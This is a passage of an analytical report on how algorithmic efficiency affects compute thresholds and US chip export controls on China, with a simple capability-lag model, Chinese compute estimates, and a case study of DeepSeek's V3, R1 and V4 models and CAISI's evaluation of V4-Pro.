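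Perplexity accounts for algorithmic efficiency much better than a FLOP count does. If a developer finds a way to reach the perplexity limit with a tenth of the compute, the limit still applies to its model and nobody needs to revise it. Developers also measure prediction error throughout a training run and can forecast it from smaller runs, so they could tell when a model was nearing the limit and stop in time. This is hard to do with most capability tests.

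But perplexity mostly misses the gains from reinforcement learning and longer inference. It would barely have separated OpenAI's GPT-4o from the far more capable o3. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 supports his first objection. It also makes the last one plausible, since a company at the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't restrict.

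The spacing of the limits would matter too. If they were 0.1 apart in log-perplexity, a company would take about four and a half years to get from one to the next at OpenAI's pace before 2026, but less than eight months at the faster pace since then. Companies would also have to agree on a common set of texts and keep it out of training data, because a model trained on the texts predicts them better without being more capable.

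## What the two trends do to chip controls

Chip controls limit the total computing power available to a country's companies, whereas a compute threshold applies to one model at a time. A Chinese lab under American controls has only the chips it can buy, rent or smuggle, however efficient its algorithms are. It has to divide those chips among experiments, training and serving users. Better algorithms also help its American competitors.

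### What a limit on total compute restricts

Final training runs use a small part of a developer's compute, so a company that is short of chips can often still do a large one by running fewer experiments beforehand or serving fewer users afterwards. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. The comparison leaves out ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which have large computing projects in Southeast Asia.

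A shortage of chips limits how many AI systems a country can run, even after its models have caught up in quality. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares these systems to remote employees. With about ten times China's compute, the United States could run about ten times as many, even if Chinese models were just as good.

Nobody outside government knows exactly how much compute Chinese companies have. The ChinaTalk newsletter's article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips they own or can rent. It measures them in H100 equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100.

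| Source of compute | Estimate (H100 equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented or built in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million, or 14% of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had produced. A separate estimate, which worked backwards from what Chinese models needed, came to nearly the same figure. This agreement makes the parts of the total look much more certain than they are, especially the largest part, rented compute, which was hardly subject to American controls at the time.

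### Keeping a rival behind and keeping it from a capability

A government may use chip controls to keep a rival behind, or to keep it from having a particular capability at all. American policy has both aims. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, wrote *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models. The rule also names dangers such models could bring, including more effective weapons of mass destruction and coordinated cyber-espionage.

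Efficiency gains defeat the second aim sooner. Suppose an American developer can use 10²⁶ FLOP for a training run and a Chinese one 10²⁵. If both adopt methods that are ten times as efficient, the American developer still has ten times as much effective compute, but the Chinese developer can now do with 10²⁵ FLOP what used to take 10²⁶. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown illustrate this with three developers of different sizes. By the time the smallest reaches a capability, the other two have moved on to substantially better models.

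### How long a lead in compute lasts

A simple model gives the capability lag, the time a follower takes to match something the leader could already do. Suppose the leader reaches a capability with C FLOP when the follower can use only C ÷ R. After t years, the capability takes C ÷ gᵗ, where g is the catch-up efficiency rate. The follower can by then use hᵗ × C ÷ R, where h is the yearly growth of its own compute. It catches up when these are equal:

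C ÷ gᵗ = hᵗ × C ÷ R

Multiplying both sides by gᵗ × R ÷ C gives (g × h)ᵗ = R, and taking logarithms gives the lag in years:

t = ln R ÷ ln (g × h)

The table gives the lag in months.

| Leader's compute advantage (R) | Efficiency 3× a year, no growth in follower's compute | Efficiency 10× a year, no growth | Efficiency 10× a year, follower's compute doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
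| 10 | 25 | 12 | 9 |
| 30 | 37 | 18 | 14 |
| 100 | 50 | 24 | 18 |

Because the lag depends on the logarithm of R, even very strict controls delay a rival for only a limited time. Doubling the leader's advantage adds less than four months to the lag if efficiency improves 10× a year, and between seven and eight months at 3×. At either rate, a government can't keep a rival from a dangerous capability for ten years with chip controls alone.

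The first aim holds up much better. If both developers use the same methods and their compute grows at the same rate, the leader always has R times as much effective compute as the other. Faster efficiency gains shorten the lag in months, but each month of lag then represents a larger difference in effective compute. A six-month lag in a fast-moving field can therefore represent the same difference as a two-year lag in a slow one.

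### The lag since 2023

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. By this measure, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

A seven-month lag is shorter than the simple model predicts for a tenfold difference in compute. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute to lag by only seven months, efficiency gains and growth in its own compute would together have to multiply its effective compute 52-fold a year. The leading Chinese developers may have been at less than a tenfold disadvantage. If efficiency improved 10× a year and their compute doubled each year, a seven-month lag would imply an American compute advantage of about six to one.

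One pair of models shows that a follower can catch up within months using much less compute. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, trained with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in February 2025. That November, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored slightly higher on the index with about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighth as much. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given score would fall roughly 19-fold a year, though some of the difference reflects the two companies' methods rather than anything researchers learned between the releases.

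The model also assumes that the follower can use a new method at once. In practice, the follower has to work out what the leader did and then complete its own training run, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. A small academic team took about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2. Training on the leader's outputs could shorten the lag, because the follower may then need several times less compute. The model includes this reduction only if the estimate of g does.

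National totals can also be misleading. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the American foreign-policy institute CSIS, argues that what matters is whether China can bring enough chips together for one lab to match the American leaders. Suppose the United States has seven times China's compute. If the largest American lab uses a fifth of the American total and China gives 70% of its own to a single lab, the American lab has only twice as much compute as the Chinese one. This would leave China with far less compute for its other labs and for everyone who uses AI. CSIS also expects the strategy to become harder as the largest training runs grow to need millions of chips.

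Finally, the leader may use its models to speed up its own research. Epoch AI thinks this effect is still modest but could grow within a few years, which would widen the lag even if the compute ratio stayed the same. The leader may also keep its strongest models in-house, in which case a comparison of released models understates the lag.

### Why longer inference makes total compute more valuable

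A follower can also match the leader by using more inference compute. At the rough exchange rate between training and inference compute, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute can get similar results on suitable tasks by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute per answer. But if it also has a tenth as many chips for serving users, it can produce only a hundredth to a thousandth as many answers.

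Chip controls can limit how widely a rival uses a capability even when they can't stop the rival from having it, but they hardly restrict anyone who needs only a few answers from a model. A rival that catches up by using more inference compute also falls behind again if the leader does the same.

Reinforcement learning and synthetic data make the total stock of chips even more important. Both use a lot of inference during development, so a company that has too few chips to serve users may also have too few to generate training data. But the chips used for this inference needn't be as good, or as close together, as those used for a large pre-training run.

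### What training and inference need from a chip

Thousands of chips work on the same model in a large training run. At each step, they calculate corrections to the parameters from different pieces of data and combine the results before starting the next step. If the connections between them (the interconnect) are slow, the chips have to wait, and one faulty chip can delay many others. Inference is easier to divide because one group of chips can run a copy of the model without exchanging data with other groups, so a company can serve users from many small data centres.

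The first American controls, in October 2022, restricted chips based on both their arithmetic speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had about the same arithmetic speed as its restricted chips but slower connections. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies bought almost 240,000 of these chips in a year, before the United States banned them too.

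Inference often depends more on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. A model handles a user's request in two stages, prefill and decode. In prefill, it processes all the request's tokens together, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads. In decode, which makes up nearly all of long reasoning, it produces its output one token at a time, and for each token it has to read its active parameters again, along with stored results from earlier tokens.

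Huawei's Ascend 950DT can perform about 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second and read 4 terabytes of memory per second, according to Epoch AI. If it runs a model with 100 billion one-byte parameters, each new token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations, or 0.2 milliseconds at full speed. But reading the 100 gigabytes of parameters takes 25 milliseconds, so the chip can give one user at most 40 tokens a second. A chip with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory speed would be no faster for that user.

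The chip can answer many users at once, using a single reading of the parameters for everyone's next token. With about 125 users, the arithmetic would take as long as the reading. In practice, each user's stored results also take up memory and bandwidth, particularly during long reasoning, so memory often remains the limit.

### The H20

After the United States tightened its export limits on chips' arithmetic speed in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market. The H20 had about 15% of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200 but very high memory bandwidth. For some inference work it was better than the H100, which Nvidia could not sell in China. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* reports that the H20's peak output was 20% higher than the H100's, and that it took 25% less time per token when serving few users at once.

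ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies bought nearly 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. These chips equal about 224,000 H100s in arithmetic performance, but they equal almost seven times as many for work on which an H20 does as well as an H100. A control that mainly limited arithmetic performance had left China with a large supply of good inference chips just as reasoning models were making inference more valuable.

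The division between training chips and inference chips is also imprecise. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility that it used to train a large model. H20s are also well suited to the long outputs that reinforcement learning requires. A chip permitted because it is mainly good for inference can therefore help a company train its next model.

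American policy on chip sales to China has since gone back and forth. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) allowed some advanced chips to be sold to China from January, provided that shipments of each product to China stayed below half of its shipments to American users. Tao reports in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) that shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, had halted by late November.

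### What Chinese-made chips can do

Chinese chips are closer to Nvidia's in inference than in training. The Ascend 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100 but similar memory bandwidth. Epoch AI assumes it will cost $20,000, compared with $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 gives about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips give the same bandwidth per dollar. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* estimates that a B300 does the inference work of three to five Ascend chips, although its rated arithmetic speed is nearly seven times as high.

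Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips in one fast network, while a rack of Nvidia's has 72. The drawback is that the system uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia setup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

Training is harder than inference for Chinese chip suppliers to support. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* points out that Chinese developers each get only part of the domestic supply, and that many of the chips have defects. A company serving users can work around both problems by sending requests to whatever chips are working. Tao reports in the state newspaper *Global Times* that Chinese analysts make a similar distinction. They say domestic processors can already handle many inference tasks, but expect the gap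 between the best Chinese and American models to last for some time.

Even for inference, there are far too few Chinese chips to replace Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output will be equivalent to 23 million. Chinese chipmakers are mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right next to the processor. Huawei has used up much of its stockpile of foreign-made memory, and with only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through the end of 2028.

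Huawei has responded by making two versions of the Ascend 950. One has slower, more plentiful memory and is meant for prefill. The other has high-bandwidth memory for work that needs it, such as decode. Because of the shortage, the export controls on memory that the United States has applied to China since December 2024 have a large effect on inference. A ban on fast processors restricts a company much less when its chips spend most of their time waiting for memory.

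### The rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could get around the ban on importing Nvidia's best chips by renting them in another country. A rule in force since 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the supplier knows it will provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule covers compute for running models as well as training them, but exempts recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

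Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the American government sees a high risk of diversion. Shipments to companies that have American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements.

The definition of a large amount of compute is itself a threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes:

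H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take a little over five months to perform the 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations used to train Kimi K2 Thinking. If algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, the same chips could train an equally capable model a year later in about 16 days. Efficiency gains therefore weaken this limit on computing capacity much as they weaken a threshold on the compute used to train a single model.

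Data centres that work as one system count together towards the limit, but a company that rented smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres might stay within it. This would be awkward for a large training run but would suit inference well. Enforcement also depends on what suppliers know about their customers, including who owns them.

If Chinese companies lost all the overseas compute in ChinaTalk's estimate, their total would fall by 36%. In the lag model, this would put them another two months behind at 10× a year, or five months at 3×. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use overseas data centres for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But a company can upload its data once and do the whole run in one place, so the distance shouldn't matter much.

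Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If releases were twelve months apart instead of six, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. This would add three months to its average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before.

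Z.ai has also fallen behind schedule. It had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November, and one source said the new rule could delay it to early 2027 or later. American companies have also contributed to the delay by making it harder to train on their models' outputs. These forecasts came from people close to the companies within days of the rule taking effect, so they are better evidence that the companies depend on overseas compute than of how long the delays will be.

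### Two paths to 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how American policy would change the ratio of compute in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms. In one scenario, the Trump administration makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers, and the American advantage peaks at 7:1 in 2027. In the other, the United States enforces the rule on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws export licences for the H200. This doubles the 2027 advantage from 6:1 to 12:1.

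By 2030, the result also depends heavily on how many chips China can make. The table applies the lag model to each of Rhodium Group's ratios, assuming no further growth in Chinese compute.

| American policy | Chinese chip production | American advantage in 2030 | Lag in months at 3× a year | Lag in months at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | strong growth | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| Deals with China | weak growth | 5 | 18 | 8 |
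| Strict enforcement | strong growth | 5 | 18 | 8 |
| Strict enforcement | weak growth | 17 | 31 | 15 |

With weak Chinese production, strict enforcement adds six or seven months to the lag at 10× a year and 13 months at 3×. With strong production, it adds two to six months. Enforcement has a much larger effect on total use, because a US advantage of 17 to 1 instead of 5 to 1 leaves Chinese companies with less than a third as much compute, relative to the United States, for running models and doing research. The lags are rough estimates because national ratios don't show how much compute any one developer has.

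How much a few extra months are worth depends on the pace of AI development. Rhodium Group describes a disagreement over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States has limited time to use its compute advantage before AI research is largely automated. They also argue that the United States can slow its own development for safety only if China slows too. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang and others see self-improvement as another step in ordinary progress, and would rather keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips.

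Rhodium Group expects the United States to adopt neither policy in full. Fear of Chinese retaliation and shifts in who has influence in the White House could keep US policy somewhere between the two, while China continues to develop its own chips.

### Whether controls speed up what they are meant to delay

Chip controls may give Chinese researchers a stronger reason to use compute efficiently. CSIS expects China to look for algorithms that make the controls less relevant, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* connects chip limits with the rise of efficient open-weight models from China. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 four days after the remote-access rule took effect. The model has 750 billion parameters, and the company says it matches models with two to three trillion. Z.ai must have begun developing it well before the rule, but one would expect this kind of work from a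 company short of chips.

The extra efficiency would have to be very large to cancel the effect of the controls. Suppose the controls raise the American compute advantage from 5× to 10×. With efficiency gains of 10× a year, the lag grows from about eight months to twelve. To bring it back to eight, the controls would also have to raise the yearly efficiency gain from 10× to 27×. Compute scarcity is unlikely to cause such a large increase. Epoch AI points out that many of the most important advances, including reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of compute, which can test more ideas and pay more for researchers.

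American companies can also copy the efficient training methods that Chinese companies publish. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* argued in early 2025 that American companies would use such methods to build stronger models rather than to spend less on compute. Doing so protects the American lead but does not keep dangerous capabilities out of others' reach. If a shortage of chips leads Chinese developers to discover and publish ways to train with less compute, the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls for everyone, including groups that neither government wants to have it.

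Critics of the controls take the seven-month lag as evidence that Chinese companies have managed well without the best chips. Anthropic, which competes with those companies, considers the controls very successful and attributes the short lag to Chinese talent, gaps in the rules and training on American models' outputs. If the remote-access rule closes the largest gap in the rules and the lag hardly changes over the next year or two, Anthropic's explanation will look weaker.

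The argument about self-reliance is stronger over a longer period. American restrictions give Chinese companies a guaranteed market for domestic chips, and Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who expect the latest restrictions to add to Beijing's efforts to become self-reliant. In Rhodium Group's figures, strict enforcement with strong Chinese production leads to the same 5-to-1 ratio in 2030 as a looser policy with weak production. If strict controls caused the stronger production, they would have gained the United States nothing by then.

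That is probably too pessimistic. China was trying to do without American chips even when it could buy them, so much of the growth in its production would happen under either policy. It also still lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which separate controls keep out of the country. And strict enforcement would give the United States its larger advantage in 2027, before new Chinese factories could make up the difference.

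## DeepSeek as a test case

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that already owned large computing clusters and employed engineers skilled at using them efficiently. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, its reported training costs were so low that investors began to doubt how many AI chips the world would need. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025). DeepSeek's papers describe its methods and training runs in enough detail to check how much of its success came from efficient training and how much from American chips.

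### V3 and its training cost

DeepSeek released V3, a mixture-of-experts model, in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for each token. The model uses many small experts rather than a few large ones. Some experts process every token, while a router scores the rest and uses those scores to choose among them for each token.

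If the router sends too many tokens to the same few experts, the chips that hold the other experts sit idle. Developers usually prevent this by penalising uneven loads during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers this number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The number affects which experts the router picks, but not how much weight their results get.

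V3 also has an unusual form of attention. For every earlier token, a model stores lists of numbers called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recompute them whenever it produces a new token. Attention has many parallel parts, called heads, and each normally has its own keys and values. In a long text, this cache takes up a lot of memory. V3 stores one compressed list per token in each layer, and reconstructs the keys and values of all the heads from it:

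compressed list = compression matrix × the token's internal state

keys and values = expansion matrices × compressed list

Multi-head latent attention saves memory by storing a compressed list of numbers for each token instead of full keys and values. If a layer has 100 heads, with 100 numbers in each key and each value, the normal method stores 20,000 numbers per token. A compressed list of 500 numbers takes up 2.5% of that space. This mainly helps during inference, because a chip can serve more users or handle longer texts with the same memory.

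The third saving comes from low-precision training. Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory and which the chips process faster. Rounding errors can spoil a training run, and DeepSeek was the first to show that the method works for a model this large. Low precision saves chip time, which helps a company that is short of chips. It doesn't bring the model any further below a compute threshold, because an 8-bit multiplication adds as much to the FLOP count as a 16-bit one.

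DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which had slower chip-to-chip connections than the H100 because of American export rules. In a mixture-of-experts model, tokens travel constantly between chips that hold different experts. DeepSeek wrote software that transfers one group of tokens while the chips process another, so the chips spend almost no time waiting for data.

The whole run took 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to the famous figure of $5.576 million. The figure covers pre-training, post-training and a stage that extended the length of text the model could handle. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* notes that it leaves out earlier research and test runs. It includes 5,000 chip-hours of post-training, although CSIS describes it as covering only the final pre-training run. Those 5,000 hours can hardly include the training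 of the early R1 model whose reasoning DeepSeek used to improve V3, since the reinforcement learning for R1's first published version took 101,000 hours.

The reported hours are plausible. By the usual formula, V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training, on chips that match the H100's arithmetic speed. At their peak 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. DeepSeek would therefore have needed to reach 35% of that peak, which is an ordinary rate and is easier to achieve when much of the arithmetic uses the faster 8-bit format.

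The full cost of developing V3 was much higher. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs accounted for about 10% to 23% of spending on research and development compute. If V3's share was similar, DeepSeek spent roughly $25 million to $58 million on compute to develop it. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which CSIS cites, estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on servers. Only part of that spending counts toward V3, because a company uses its servers for many models over several years.

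### R1 and reinforcement learning

R1 is V3's underlying network with further training in reasoning. DeepSeek first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning alone, without showing the model any human examples of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method, called group relative policy optimization. For each question, usually from mathematics or programming, the model produces 16 attempts. A program checks whether each final answer is correct and whether the attempt follows the required format. The training then compares each attempt with the others in its group:

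advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct and each earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. Older methods train a second large network alongside the model to estimate how well it should do. Comparing attempts with each other removes the need for that network.

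If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. R1-Zero initially scored 15.6% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, thanks to V3's expensive pre-training. Its score rose to 77.9%, or 86.7% when it gave the most common answer from several attempts.

R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer during training. After 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens, and answer lengths and scores both jumped. R1's low training cost therefore came with higher inference costs, as with other reasoning models.

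R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the network on thousands of readable examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, and added training in writing, helpfulness and safety.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
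| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The reported cost of R1, $294,000, covers the training that turned V3's network into a reasoning model, which took about 5% as much chip time as training V3. It excludes the cost of training V3 and of preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips with a 30-billion-parameter model.

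DeepSeek also used 800,000 training examples, most of them generated with R1, to fine-tune six smaller models made by Alibaba and Meta. The smallest had 1.5 billion parameters, few enough to run on an ordinary computer. DeepSeek released all six for anyone to download, so a method that had recently given OpenAI an advantage spread within months to people with very little compute.

### V4 and long texts

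DeepSeek released two V4 models in April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. V4-Flash has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active. Both can handle a million tokens at once, which is useful for long reasoning and for agents that build up a long record of their work.

Ordinary attention becomes very expensive at that length, because each new token has to attend to every earlier one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a cheaper method, called compressed sparse attention. In V4-Pro it works as follows:

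1. The model combines the stored keys and values of every four tokens into a single entry, so a million tokens become 250,000 entries.
2. A small part of the network, the indexer, uses very low-precision arithmetic to score how relevant each entry is to the current token.
3. The model carries out full attention on the 1,024 entries with the highest scores, and on the last 128 tokens in uncompressed form.

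About half of the layers use a simpler method that combines every 128 tokens into one entry. A million tokens become about 7,800 entries, few enough for the model to attend to all of them. These layers give a rough view of the whole text, while the others pick out details.

With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro uses 27% as many FLOP per new token as V3.2, DeepSeek's previous main model, and 10% as much memory for stored keys and values. V4-Flash uses 10% as many FLOP and 7% as much memory as V3.2. Because V3.2 already used a form of sparse attention, the savings over ordinary attention are even larger.

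The 27% is DeepSeek's own estimate and applies only to very long texts. V4-Pro has about a third more active parameters than V3.2, so it should need more arithmetic per token for short texts, where attention accounts for little of the computation. DeepSeek also measured the FLOP in 8-bit equivalents, which give lower-precision operations less weight, so the figure is closer to a measure of chip time than to a plain count of operations.

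The saving matters most for chip controls. If each token at the end of a long text takes 27% of the arithmetic, the same chips can produce up to 3.7 times as many such tokens. The smaller cache also helps a company that is short of high-bandwidth memory.

In September 2026, DeepSeek took this approach further with V4.1-Flash. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), increasing the length of the text from 4,000 tokens to a million increases the arithmetic for each new token by only about a quarter. The main cache takes 890 bytes per token, or less than a gigabyte for a million tokens. Input also takes less computation per token than output, because most tokens of a user's request pass through only the first half of the layers, which use 8 billion active parameters, while each token of the answer uses 16 billion. This suits agents, which typically process far more text than they produce.

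### The training compute of each model

The papers give the number of active parameters and training tokens for each model, so the usual formula of 6 × active parameters × tokens produces an estimate of pre-training compute. DeepSeek has not reported these estimates as official totals.

| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
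| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

By this formula, V4-Pro's training compute is about 3% below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the formula leaves out several things that the AI Act counts.

Attention alone might be enough. V4-Pro has 61 layers, each with 128 attention heads that work with lists of 512 numbers. DeepSeek began training with sequences of 4,000 tokens. At that length, a rough estimate from these dimensions is about 6 × 10⁹ FLOP of attention per token in the forward pass, which adds around 6% to the 9.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for the parameters. The share is smaller for short documents, because DeepSeek prevented tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence. It is larger in the later stages of training,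 which used longer sequences.

Post-training adds more compute, as does generating any private synthetic data. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, programming and agent work, then trained V4 to imitate them all. Training R1 took 5% as much chip time as training V3. If V4-Pro's post-training likewise took 5% as much compute as its pre-training, the total would exceed the threshold even without counting the compute used for attention.

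The legal total is therefore probably a little above 10²⁵. But the European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so a developer could in good faith report a figure on either side of the threshold. The other three models are well below it, and DeepSeek would have to more than double V4.1-Flash's training compute to reach it.

V4.1-Flash also gives a rough measure of how quickly DeepSeek's training compute requirements are falling. The V4.1-Flash base model came five months after V4-Pro's and used 2.2 times less pre-training compute, but had about the same knowledge, reasoning and programming ability in DeepSeek's tests. That is a fall of about 7× a year, within the range of most estimates for the whole field. Two models from one company are weak evidence for a yearly rate, particularly since DeepSeek chose the tests.

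### CAISI's evaluation

*DeepSeek-V4* puts V4-Pro about three to six months behind the frontier, based on its results on reasoning benchmarks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body that tests AI models, evaluated V4-Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind, with abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before it saw the results. They cover cyberattacks, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and two were not public, so developers couldn't easily have trained their models on the answers. To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing that gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty:

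chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving the five areas equal weight. CAISI used 35 models and 16 benchmarks to draw separate trend lines for the best American and Chinese models. The American line reaches any given level about eight months before the Chinese one.

| Area | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
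|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Software | PortBench (not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% | no result |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
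| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |

On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro scored 800. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times V4-Pro's. If V4-Pro had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have a chance of about 93%.

V4-Pro came close to the American models in mathematics and science but was far behind on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cyberattack test. DeepSeek may have tuned the model to public benchmarks. CAISI's comparison with DeepSeek's own results suggests this, since V4-Pro looked about as capable as models released only two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected. But the small gap in mathematics has a simpler explanation, because several models scored over 90% on those tests, which leaves little room for a difference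 to show.

The cyberattack result is also less certain than the others, because CAISI estimated V4-Pro's score from a sample of the tasks. CAISI limited how many tokens each model could use on the agent tests. A larger limit might have helped V4-Pro or its rivals, so the results don't show what a determined user with a lot of inference compute could get from an open-weight model.

CAISI belongs to the government that imposes the chip controls, but its estimate of an eight-month lag is close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI found for Chinese models using a different index. An eight-month lag also implies a large saving in training compute. According to outside estimates, GPT-5 took about 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly ten times V4-Pro's pre-training. If V4-Pro reached GPT-5's level eight months later, the compute needed for that level would have fallen about tenfold in that time, or around 30×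 a year. That rate is near the upper end of the usual range, and part of it reflects differences between the two companies rather than progress over those months.

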